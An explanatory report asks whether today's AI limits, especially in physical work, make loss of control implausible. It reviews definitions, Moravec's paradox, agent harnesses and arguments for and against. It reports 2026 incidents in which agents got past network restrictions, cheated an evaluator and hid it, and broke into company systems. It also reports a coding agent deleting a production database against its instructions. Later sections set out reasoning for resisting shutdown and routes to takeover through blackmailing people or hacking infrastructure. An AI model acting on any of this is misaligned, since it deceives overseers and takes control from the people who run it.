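# Whether the Limits of Today's AI Make Loss of Control Implausible

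## What loss of control means, and the gap between abstract and physical ability

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Nothing of that severity has happened. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener voiced this worry in the early decades of computer science. A 2025 California law includes loss of control among the incidents that AI developers must report, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists it as a risk that developers must assess.

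Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some who find it implausible point to the limits of current AI systems, which are most visible in physical work. Some AI systems can prove theorems and write large programs, while robots struggle with ordinary manual jobs. How much this physical shortfall matters depends partly on what "loss of control" means.

### Rival definitions

The definition above follows the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with advice from experts from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The first edition (2025) had a slightly different test, which required "no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that this phrase left it unclear whether loss of control includes cases in which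 people can recover control, but only with great difficulty and at great cost. The 2026 wording includes such cases.

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), whose 40 members the General Assembly appointed, gave a different definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. Under this definition, people lose control once they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own, whether or not they later regain it. A system that nobody could reliably stop for one afternoon would meet this definition even if engineers regained control by the evening, but it would not meet the one set by Bengio and colleagues.

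A third definition, from *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), is that developers lose control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Read literally, this is even looser, because a system can surprise its developers and still be easy to switch off.

An incident in the summer of 2026 shows why the choice of definition matters. According to the summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, AI agents in cybersecurity training and evaluations at OpenAI got around network restrictions between May and July. Agents in different runs communicated with one another when they should have had no contact. Agents also cheated an evaluator, tried to conceal the cheating, and broke into parts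 of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, and people then stopped the activity. One can argue that this was loss of control by the panel's definition until people stopped it, but it was not by the definition of Bengio and colleagues. The panel treated the incident as a warning about one possible route to loss of control and did not estimate how likely a severe case is. People who call loss of control implausible mean the severe kind, since hardly anyone denies that AI systems sometimes disobey.

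### Active and passive loss, and three degrees

Loss of control can be active or passive. In active loss of control, AI systems work against human oversight, for instance by hiding what they do or making themselves hard to shut down. They might do so because somebody built or instructed them to, or because training left them with goals that nobody intended. In passive loss of control, people hand over decisions until they can no longer oversee them or take them back. For example, a bank might let AI systems decide on loans because its rivals do. The systems are faster than the staff and usually right, so the staff stop checking their decisions, and after some years nobody at the bank could do the job unaided.

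The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* traced passive loss of control partly to this sort of competition and partly to automation bias, the well-documented habit of relying on a machine's recommendation without examining it. There is also some early evidence that skills fade. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of working with AI. That is far from a society being unable to take back control of its decisions. Researchers have studied passive loss much less than active loss.

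Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research instead sorted cases of loss of control by degree, using severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

- **Deviation** is minor and easily stopped. An AI coding system deleted a company's production database although its instructions forbade changes. In another case OpenAI's agent Operator bought goods for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
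- **Bounded loss of control** is severe but stoppable. In one scenario from the literature, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People pull the machines offline in the end, and recovery takes a long time.
- **Strict loss of control** is severe and lasting. Human extinction is the standard example.

Stix and colleagues reached these categories by reading 130 works on the future of AI. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions in policy documents, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate their economic damage. Eight of the 12 fell under bounded loss and four, all extinctions, under strict loss. They set the line between deviation and the other categories at about $1.4 billion of damage, adapted from a threshold the US government uses for national-level events, and none of the 12 fell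 below it. They concluded that deviation should not count as loss of control.

Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so their graph could not have shown a disaster that was enormous but brief. They also surveyed outcomes that researchers have imagined, so their results don't show which outcomes are likely. Their vocabulary is still useful, because an argument that rules out extinction may not rule out the locked-out hospital.

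### Three conditions, and the abilities behind the first

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for active loss of control. An AI system must have the capability to undermine human control, the propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. That opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can access, and what it has permission to do.

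The argument from present limits is that loss of control is implausible because of what AI systems cannot do now. This argument is about capability, so that is the focus here, and the discussion covers whether AI systems would want to escape control only where an argument depends on it.

However, the conditions are not fully separable. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* stressed that how much ability a system needs depends on where it runs and what safeguards surround it. An AI system that already holds the passwords to a power grid needs less skill to do damage there than one that must first break in. The ability needed rises with better safeguards and falls with careless deployment, so there is no fixed level of ability at which loss of control becomes possible.

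Bengio and colleagues list seven relevant abilities, which in their judgement systems had shown only in early forms by February 2026:

| Ability | What it consists of |
| --- | --- |
| Agentic capabilities | Making and carrying out plans independently, delegating tasks, using many kinds of tool, and reaching short-term and long-term goals despite obstacles |
| Deception | Systematically producing false beliefs in others, including beliefs about the system's own aims and actions |
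| Theory of mind | Inferring and predicting people's beliefs, motives and reasoning |
| Situational awareness | Finding and using information about itself, about how people can modify it, and about its setting, such as whether it is in a test |
| Oversight evasion | Getting round monitoring or disabling it |
| Persuasion | Convincing others to act in a certain way or to hold certain beliefs |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Creating or maintaining copies or variants of itself in various circumstances |

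These terms describe only what a system does and the effects of its actions, so saying that a system deceives implies nothing about whether it is conscious.

The list includes no physical skills, such as lifting, carrying, repairing or building things. The 2025 edition had a longer table of ten abilities, including developing AI, attacking computer systems and doing general research, but no physical skills either. General research comes closest, since much of it takes place in laboratories.

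The omission of physical abilities is only limited evidence that they are unnecessary, because Bengio and colleagues call their list non-exhaustive and report that experts disagree about which combination of abilities would be enough. The list also covers only getting out of human control. Staying out of it might take other abilities, since computers need electricity and spare parts. The list does show that the researchers most focused on this risk do not have a robot in mind when they describe it.

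### Moravec's observation

In this report, "the physical gap" means how far AI systems' physical abilities lag behind their abilities in abstract work. Roboticists noticed it decades ago. Tasks that people find hard, such as chess, have been easy for machines, while perception and movement have been hard. This is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who described it in the 1980s.

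*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes researchers' shock at finding that computers were much better at reasoning than at handling physical objects. By 1965 computers could prove theorems in logic and geometry and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s, groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Stanford University attached cameras and robot arms to computers. The reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs did much worse than a six-month-old child. They took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. The disparity remained twenty years later. Two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon University played chess at the level of the world's top 100 players, but somebody had to type in the moves. A robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would have been complex and unreliable.

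Moravec concluded that, in an absolute sense, "reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting". He argued that evolution has made large parts of the brain efficient at seeing and moving, because humans and their ancestors have depended on both to survive for hundreds of millions of years. The kind of reasoning that chess requires is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the brain is badly organised for it. People are not very good at it, but they did not notice because they had nothing better to compare themselves with. Because every human and most animals can see and move, nobody thought of these as accomplishments.

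He also tried to quantify the gap. By comparing the human retina with computer vision programs, he estimated that matching the retina would take a billion computations per second, and matching the whole brain ten trillion. He estimated that the average computer of the day was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. These figures are rough, because he extrapolated the one for the brain from the retina alone. Later critics have also questioned the paradox itself.

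Moravec, who gave the best-known account of the gap between abstract and physical ability, expected it to close. He thought it was largely a matter of computing power, which had been growing a thousandfold every twenty years, and he expected hardware to match even the well-developed parts of human intelligence in less than fifty years. He predicted that after 2050, machines with human perception and movement and superior reasoning could replace people in every essential task.

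### How an AI agent acts

Most of the recent concern is about AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or other programs. An agent is usually built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. A language model cannot open a file or send an email by itself. A second, conventional program, which engineers call a harness, does that for it.

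Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, described how this works in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. Suppose a user asks for a diagram in a project's introductory file. The harness assembles a long text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The prompt contains general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the folder in which the agent is working, and the user's request. The model can reply with a final answer or with a request to use a tool, in this case a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back. The model can then use the file's contents to request an edit. The loop continues until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool request.

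A single task may take hundreds of such rounds, and the prompt grows with each one. Every model can handle only a limited amount of text at a time, so when the prompt gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter stand-in for what has happened so far.

The model outputs only text, so what an agent can do in the world depends on which programs act on that text and what limits they have. In Codex, the built-in command line runs inside a sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network. Tools that the user connects from outside do not run in the sandbox, and Bolin notes that they have to enforce their own limits. Nothing in the loop confines the tools to office work, so a program that steers a machine could be on the agent's list of tools alongside one that searches the web.

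### The uneven state of AI in late 2026

Agents of this kind have improved fast on computers, but the technology's abilities are very uneven. In mathematics, leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions in 2025, and AI systems have since proved famous theorems. In software, Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Agents now write large programs. Robots still struggle with ordinary manual work such as household chores. AI systems have also had weaknesses in abstract work. According to the same February report, leading systems had trouble counting the objects in a picture, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long pieces of work.

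Some conclude from this record that AI could not manage without people, because people still do the work that keeps power stations and data centres running. Others answer that an AI system that can use tools and pursue long tasks on computers doesn't need a body. Does the physical gap make loss of control implausible? If so, how much does agents' progress on computer tasks weaken that conclusion?

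## The view that present limits make loss of control implausible

People who find loss of control implausible because of AI's weaknesses seldom set out their reasoning step by step, but most of it fits this pattern:

1. An AI system would need certain abilities to escape human control and stay out of it.
2. Today's AI systems lack at least one of those abilities.
3. Nothing in sight will supply what they lack.
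4. So loss of control is implausible.

Premises 1 and 2 support the conclusion that today's systems will not escape control. The stronger conclusion, that no foreseeable system will escape control, also requires premise 3.

Versions of the argument differ over what today's AI lacks. Some people say it lacks an understanding of the physical world. This version is disputed mainly over premise 2, because researchers disagree about how much of the world language models already understand. Others say AI lacks a body. Hardly anybody doubts that robots are clumsy, so the dispute is mainly over premise 1, and whether escaping control requires a body. Still others say AI lacks reliability, meaning that it doesn't succeed consistently when it repeats a task or the conditions change. Most evidence suggests that today's agents are unreliable, so the dispute is mainly over premise 3, and how long they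 will stay that way.

### Understanding the physical world

Yann LeCun used to be chief AI scientist at Meta and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio are deeply concerned about AI's risks. But LeCun isn't worried "at all" that it will wipe out humanity, as Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026).

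LeCun's argument begins with how language models learn. During training, a model receives a stretch of text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate program then adjusts the model so that the right word gets a higher probability. This works because the vocabulary is finite. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, LeCun told a conference in July 2026 that the same approach fails on video, where predicting the next frame pixel by pixel is hopeless because most of what happens in the physical world is unpredictable. Nobody could say, for example, how each leaf on a tree will move in the next second. Video generators deal with this by inventing plausible details. Quartz gave the example of a user who asks for a video of somebody putting down a cup of coffee and picking it up a minute later. In the video, the cup may change colour, move across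 the table or vanish.

LeCun thinks that planning depends on predicting what actions will lead to. As he explained to Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, people plan by simulating events in their heads. Someone going to Paris divides the trip into a few large steps, such as getting to the airport, and then divides those into smaller ones, without planning which muscles to move. At each level, they have some idea of what an action will lead to. A system that cannot predict the results of physical actions has no way to check such a plan. LeCun concludes that language models cannot plan complex actions in the world, and that even a house cat understands cause and effect better than they do (Ynetnews, *AI godfather warns language models are a 'dead end'*, 2025).

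In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun applied this to loss of control. He said that AI taking over the world is science fiction and that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. Park (2026), in *Yann LeCun: "AI ruling humanity is science fiction"*, an article in Korean, also reported him saying that current AI replays knowledge people have already built up, except in mathematics and software development.

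That exception is large, because breaking into a network, copying files and disabling a monitoring program are all software tasks, and an agent can do them without knowing how coffee cups behave. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed in July and August 2026 that their models had got past other organisations' computer security. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about these incidents. In his view, the agents did what people had asked, and the sandboxes that should have contained them were "leaky and horribly designed".

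LeCun has a point about bad sandboxes, since people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. But a bad sandbox explains only why the agents had the opportunity. They were still able to find the leaks and use them. If he is right about the cause, safety depends on AI companies building better sandboxes, and he thinks many of them don't understand cybersecurity.

### Why easy things are hard

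Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, draws on psychology to raise similar doubts. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes four fallacies that lead people to expect humanlike AI too soon. One is to treat success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. She quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

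Another mistake is to assume that whatever people find easy must be easy for machines. Moravec's paradox contradicts this, and Mitchell extended it from seeing and moving to common sense, the largely unconscious knowledge of objects, causes and other people that even infants have in part. For instance, people play charades at parties, but the game was much harder for a machine than the board game Go because it requires acting, language and a sense of what the other players are thinking.

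Mitchell also doubted that intelligence can be separated from the body, which bears directly on loss of control. In a well-known thought experiment, the AI researcher Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent climate-control system that restores the atmosphere by getting rid of the human population. Such scenarios depend on a machine with superhuman reasoning and no common sense. According to Mitchell, research on human minds doesn't support the idea that such reasoning can exist without common sense. In people, reasoning seems closely tied to emotions, a sense of self and everyday knowledge of the world. But this evidence comes from humans, and a machine that reasons by other means might lack common sense even if its reasoning were superhuman.

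Part of this paper is now out of date. Mitchell listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following year. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), she accepts that AI can converse on seemingly any topic and has helped to solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology.

Mitchell is now troubled by how uneven AI systems' abilities are. A person who can do advanced mathematics can also do school arithmetic, but an AI system that does well at one task may do badly at a similar one. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the answer, which is 190, yet every model the researchers tested in 2025 did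 substantially worse on problems like this than on the originals. Mitchell infers that if these systems have any internal model of the world, it is not like ours.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who is far more optimistic about AI than she is, agrees that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". But he has also argued that a network cannot become good at predicting text without learning a model of the world that the text describes. The kiwi test shows that the models of 2025 were easily distracted, but it cannot settle whether he is right, because they could have been distracted with either a patchy model of the world or none. The test is also not evidence about the systems of late 2026.

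### Depending on people

The simplest version of this view concerns physical work. People do most of the manual work that keeps computers running, so an AI system that cannot do this work depends on people who can stop doing it or switch the machines off by hand. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, among others, has argued along these lines. Some people add that this dependence will last. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, for one, doubts that robots will soon have dexterous hands.

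This view applies better to severe loss of control that lasts than to severe loss of control that people can stop. An AI system that depends on people to keep running over the long term could still lock a hospital out of its computers.

### Capability without reliability

The newest version of this view is that AI systems can do remarkable things, but not dependably. Researchers measure the difference by counting successes in two ways. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, written pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that all of them succeed, written pass^k, is *p*^*k*. With *p* at 80% and four attempts, the same agent has a pass@k of 99.8% and a pass^k of 41%.

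Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, used this example to argue that published scores flatter AI systems. In a test on real tax work, for example, the best models were right 78% of the time on a single attempt but right five times running only 29% of the time. Skorburg, a philosopher, then asked what this means for four routes by which people fear that AI could take over:

- AI systems become indispensable to government officials and steer them. This requires strategies that keep working despite failures and opposition.
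- An AI system runs a criminal enterprise in secret, and nobody must catch it for months or years.
- AI systems behave well for a long time and then turn on people. They would then need robots that can replace human supply chains, so this route also runs into the physical gap.
- AI systems compromise every computer on Earth at once.

He argued that all four need AI systems that are "reliable enough to pull it off". Progress has been very fast in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train on the results, but much slower in social, political and organisational work, where answers are harder to check. Companies have adapted by limiting how much agents do without human intervention. In one survey of people who build agents, 68% of the deployed agents that researchers could measure took at most ten steps before a human intervened.

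Witkin (2026), in *AI's Reliability Gap*, similarly argued that a takeover would take thousands or even millions of precise, high-stakes actions, and that errors compound over a sequence that long. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the plan, it has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000 steps. At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to 37%, so a modest improvement in reliability could make a large difference. The calculation underestimates the chance of success for an agent that can notice and correct its mistakes.

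AI's unreliability is better evidence against a long, secret campaign than against a break-out like those of summer 2026. An agent that has to stay hidden must avoid mistakes every day, so even a small error rate will probably expose it, but an agent trying to get out of a sandbox has to succeed only once. With a 5% chance per attempt, an agent that could make 100 independent attempts would have a better than 99% chance of getting out, unless somebody noticed the failures and closed the gap. Breaking out also takes mostly programming skills, which Skorburg and Witkin both count among AI's strongest.

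### Whether the unreliability will last

Witkin went further than Skorburg and argued that AI will probably remain unreliable, which is premise 3. He pointed out that scores on standard tests rise steadily only if computing power grows exponentially. He used an estimate that effective computing power, which also counts improvements in algorithms, has grown about tenfold a year since 2022, or 10,000-fold in four years, and the models are still unreliable. He doubted that growth could continue at this pace, because AI companies' spending on data centres was about to exceed the cash from their operations, and electricity in the United States was running short.

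He also thought that the most productive recent training method would not carry over to most office work. Since late 2024, much of the improvement has come from having models attempt problems with checkable answers and reinforcing whatever worked. Most office tasks have no agreed measure of success, and two clients may want different things from the same report. The work also changes, so an expensive round of training may be out of date before it recovers its cost. Finally, on two tests that he thought came closer to measuring reliability, one on customer support at a bank and one on factual accuracy, scores had mostly risen more slowly than on a general index of AI ability.

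Some of this evidence is weaker. Witkin's two tests report the share of tasks that a model gets right, so they measure ability at messy work as much as consistency. He also gave weight to the US government's suspension of access to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, which he expected to slow the whole industry, but Anthropic has since released newer Fable models. His point about checkable answers holds up better, because it gives a reason to expect faster progress in mathematics and programming than in other work.

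He concluded that systems that cannot replace office workers are certainly not going to take over the world. That follows only if taking over the world demands more of the same abilities that office work does. Office workers have to please clients and follow their firm's unwritten rules, and an AI system trying to escape would have less need to do either.

### Who draws which conclusion

Skorburg holds the modest conclusion that the gap between capability and reliability protects people "for now", and he wrote that it "won't stay open forever". In the meantime, he considers extinction very unlikely but thinks a recoverable catastrophe is likely, perhaps from AI-assisted cyberattacks or from unreliable agents that people have connected to weapons and infrastructure. He worries most about passive loss of control. Organisations will rebuild their work around AI to get dependable results from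 it, and they may not be able to reverse the change. The unreliability that reassures him about rebellion therefore makes him more worried that people will hand over too much.

Witkin comes close to the strong conclusion. He expects AI to remain unreliable "well into the future", but he describes himself as more than a little uncertain and says that nobody can defend this forecast with real confidence. The computer scientist Cal Newport sounds surer. In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he blames the alarming incidents on reckless experiments by companies pursuing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks ordinary safety procedures and a focus on useful products would prevent such incidents.

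LeCun also holds the strong conclusion, but he can't use premise 3 to reach it, because his complaint is about language models and he expects another kind of AI to succeed where they fail. AMI Labs is working on an approach called JEPA, which learns a simplified representation of a video and makes predictions about that, leaving out details that nobody could predict. If it works, it will give AI the understanding whose absence makes current systems seem harmless. LeCun has other reasons for his confidence about future systems, which Park reported from Seoul. He expects AI to improve gradually and in many fields, so that no overwhelmingly powerful system can appear suddenly, and he thinks that with proper safety standards developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. These claims are about the pace of progress and the quality of engineering, and they could be true or false however limited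 today's AI is.

Mitchell draws neither conclusion. She questions how soon AI will resemble human intelligence and how far anyone should trust the tests. In The Yale Review, she described a view of AI as a social technology, like the printing press or a library, and noted that people who see it instead as an agent that may go rogue will want much stricter regulation. The magazine subtitled her essay "The Dangerous Unknowns at the Heart of LLMs", but she wrote in *On AI and "Jagged Intelligence"* that she had suggested "The Nature of AI's Intelligence".

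### Answers to the charge of having been wrong before

Critics often reply that sceptics keep naming things AI cannot do, which AI then does. Yann LeCun answers that current systems fool us into thinking they are smart because they handle language so well (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). His evidence is that language models can pass the bar exam, but there are still no household robots and no cars that can drive themselves anywhere, in any conditions.

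Driverless taxis support this answer only in part. As Skorburg described, Waymo spent more than ten years on the problem and started in the sunny suburbs of Phoenix, where the roads were new and followed a grid. By June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. They still can't drive everywhere, so LeCun's statement holds. But a machine can evidently do a difficult physical job well within set boundaries without a human's all-round understanding of the world.

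Mitchell answers that AI's test scores have often exaggerated its abilities. GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests that it had seen the earlier problems during training. Another system seemed skilled at recognising skin cancer until researchers found that it relied partly on rulers, which appear more often in photographs of malignant growths. These are good reasons to distrust a high score on an old test, but they do not explain away AI's contributions to unsolved problems in mathematics, because the training data could not have contained answers that nobody had found.

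Witkin concedes that no serious person can still deny that AI at its best does astounding things, and he knows that people mock the claim that deep learning has "hit a wall". But he argues that the failed predictions were about capability, while his is about reliability, which researchers have only begun to measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used summary of progress, takes each model's highest score on each test, and none of its tests measures how often a model succeeds on every attempt at a task. Witkin wants a similar index for reliability. His forecast would be wrong if reliability scores rose as steeply as capability scores.

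## The view that an AI without a body could still escape control

The best-known reply to the argument from present limits rejects its first premise, that an AI system would need physical skill to escape control. On this view, although robots are clumsy, a system that plans well and can reach the internet could get people and machines to do its physical work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this case in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made it more bluntly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yoshua Bengio also takes the danger seriously, and the *International AI Safety Report*, which he chairs, lists no physical skill among the abilities relevant to loss of control.

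In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned that unless AI companies spent more time on safeguards, a swarm of agents could be capable of seizing the internet within six to twelve months, ABC News reported. The agents would not need robots to do this. Longer arguments also address whether agents that held the internet could take control of factories and power stations.

### The abilities that matter

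Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI system take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, they are improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, researching technology and making money. None of these is physical, but a system could use hacking to steal hardware and infrastructure, and research to develop weapons. It might need only some of these abilities at first, since a system that was very good at AI research could build the others.

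Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do combined. He imagined a takeover in four phases, the first three of which are mostly software work and deception. First, researchers build a system that helps to improve itself. Second, the system becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and its abilities grow explosively. Third, it forms a long-term plan in secret while behaving well. Fourth, it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

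Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set a lower bar. He was concerned with systems that have three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or military and political strategy.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
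- **Strategic awareness.** Its model is good enough to predict, about as well as people can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

Carlsmith counted a system as having "objectives" if one can predict its behaviour by treating it as choosing actions for their results, regardless of how it works internally.

Driverless cars show why motor skill is not on Carlsmith's list. They move a tonne or more of metal through traffic, and Carlsmith thought that some of them plan in his sense. But they model only routes and the behaviour of other road users, so they lack strategic awareness. A faulty car may crash, but it will not plan to prevent a recall. Carlsmith drew the same contrast with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not work against the people cleaning it up, whereas a capable agent with the wrong objectives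 might.

Carlsmith also warned that arguments like "people do this task using that ability, so machines will need it too" have often been wrong. He raised this because it weakens the case for his own expectation that useful AI will have to plan as people do. It also weakens the case for Melanie Mitchell's doubt that reasoning can exist without humanlike common sense.

### From a goal to a reason to seek power

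Why would a system with these abilities use them against people? The usual answer does not assume that it is malicious or that it values its own life. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, began with what he called the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A very intelligent system could therefore have a goal as odd as calculating the digits of pi for ever. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

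1. The system has a goal that lies some way in the future.
2. It is more likely to achieve the goal if it is still running then and still has the same goal. This gives it a reason to avoid shutdown and to prevent changes to its goal.
3. Money, computing power, energy and better technology would also improve its chances, so it has a reason to acquire them.
4. People can shut the system down or retrain it, and they control most of those resources.
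5. A system capable enough to recognise all this will tend to resist people's control, unless something else in its goals or its situation outweighs these reasons.

The second and third steps rest on what Bostrom called instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. Even a modest goal might not limit the resources an agent seeks. An agent built to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, if it had no better use for its time and the checks had no downside for it.

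Carlsmith gave a small example from an experiment at OpenAI. Two teams of AI players learned hide-and-seek in a simulated room with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps because these affected who won. But the researchers were not trying to discourage this, so the experiment does not show how hard it would be to train AI players out of this behaviour.

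The argument depends most on its fifth step, which philosophers have attacked. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separated three claims that are easily confused. The first is that power would help with a wide range of goals, the second is that a wide range of agents would therefore pursue it, and the third is that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He wrote that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. In his view, the leading arguments do not establish the third claim, which a catastrophe requires.

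In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the thesis for an agent whose desires are chosen at random. He found that such an agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and, as Bostrom had conjectured, towards preserving its desires. This finding is weaker than Bostrom's claim that almost any intelligent agent is likely to pursue these goals.

Thorstad also argued that language models understand morality too well to make the blunders in the classic stories. In one, by Stuart Russell, a superintelligent system told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumours to run more trials. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, since a model may describe good behaviour in a conversation and act otherwise when pursuing a task. Carlsmith had already pointed out that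 a system may understand what people want without having that as its objective. The agents that cheated an evaluator at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 could presumably have explained why cheating was wrong. But their behaviour fell far short of trying to disempower humanity, so it does not establish Thorstad's third claim either.

### When defying people would pay

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith conceded that he had earlier left instrumental convergence "too amorphous". A system may have some reason to seek power and still have better reasons not to. His revised account requires three sets of conditions. The system's behaviour must come from coherent planning that considers defying people as an option. The system must care about results far enough in the future to leave time to gain power and use it, which an agent with ten minutes to finish a programming task may not. It must also judge defying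 people to be better, all things considered, than its best alternative.

He illustrated the last condition with an employee who could steal $10 million from her company by hacking its payment system. She weighs how much she wants the money for a life on the run (*A*), how much she dislikes the lying and stealing it would take (*I*), how bad failure would be (*F*), and how content she is with her present job (*S*). If *p* is her chance of success, one can write the comparison as a rough formula. She steals if

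*p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*.

Suppose that, on some scale, *A* is 100, *I* is 30, *F* is 200 and *S* is 40. At Carlsmith's even odds the left side is −65, so she stays honest. She would steal only if she thought her chance of success was above about 89%.

The older literature mostly concerned an AI system so far ahead of everyone else that it could easily take over the world in many different ways. Such a system's chance of success, *p*, is close to one, so failure hardly matters. Its aversion to the path it takes, *I*, is small because it can choose the path it dislikes least. The test is then only whether *A* exceeds *S*, and even a slight preference for having power would be enough. For weaker systems, all the terms matter. Carlsmith noted in 2021 that most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, but most do not try to found a billion-dollar company.

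Even if an AI system needs no body to begin an escape, a lasting takeover is less likely to succeed, and would gain the system less, if its computers will fail without human maintenance. A system that plans well would take this into account, so its dependence on people gives it a reason to cooperate. That reason holds only while the dependence lasts, and only if the system's goals extend far enough into the future for maintenance to matter.

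### Four routes to physical power

Writers who hold this view describe four ways an AI without a body could act in the physical world. It could pay or persuade people, use equipment that computers already control, direct robots that others have built, or invent new technology.

The simplest way for an AI without a body to act in the world is to use people. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI could pay, blackmail or trick people, or just ask for help. Carlsmith adds promises, moral or political appeals, and threats. The AI would need a way to reach people and something to motivate them, such as money or a convincing story. If the work is illegal or alarming, it would also have to hide what it is doing. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a language model that caused hundreds of people to turn up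 for a Halloween parade that did not exist. They also mention the many users who demanded GPT-4o back after OpenAI withdrew it, partly for flattering users too much. Neither system was trying to recruit anybody. But going to a parade takes only an evening, and complaining online takes less. Getting strangers to keep a data centre running after the police had ordered them to stop would be much harder.

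An AI system would need help from fewer people if it could use equipment that computers already run, such as electrical grids, factories and vehicles. Carlsmith thought such equipment would be easier to control than anything that depends on human labour, and that there would be much more of it by the time dangerous systems existed. The system would need either permission to use the equipment or enough hacking skill to take control of it. He stressed that its hacking would have to beat the defences of the time, which other AI systems might have strengthened.

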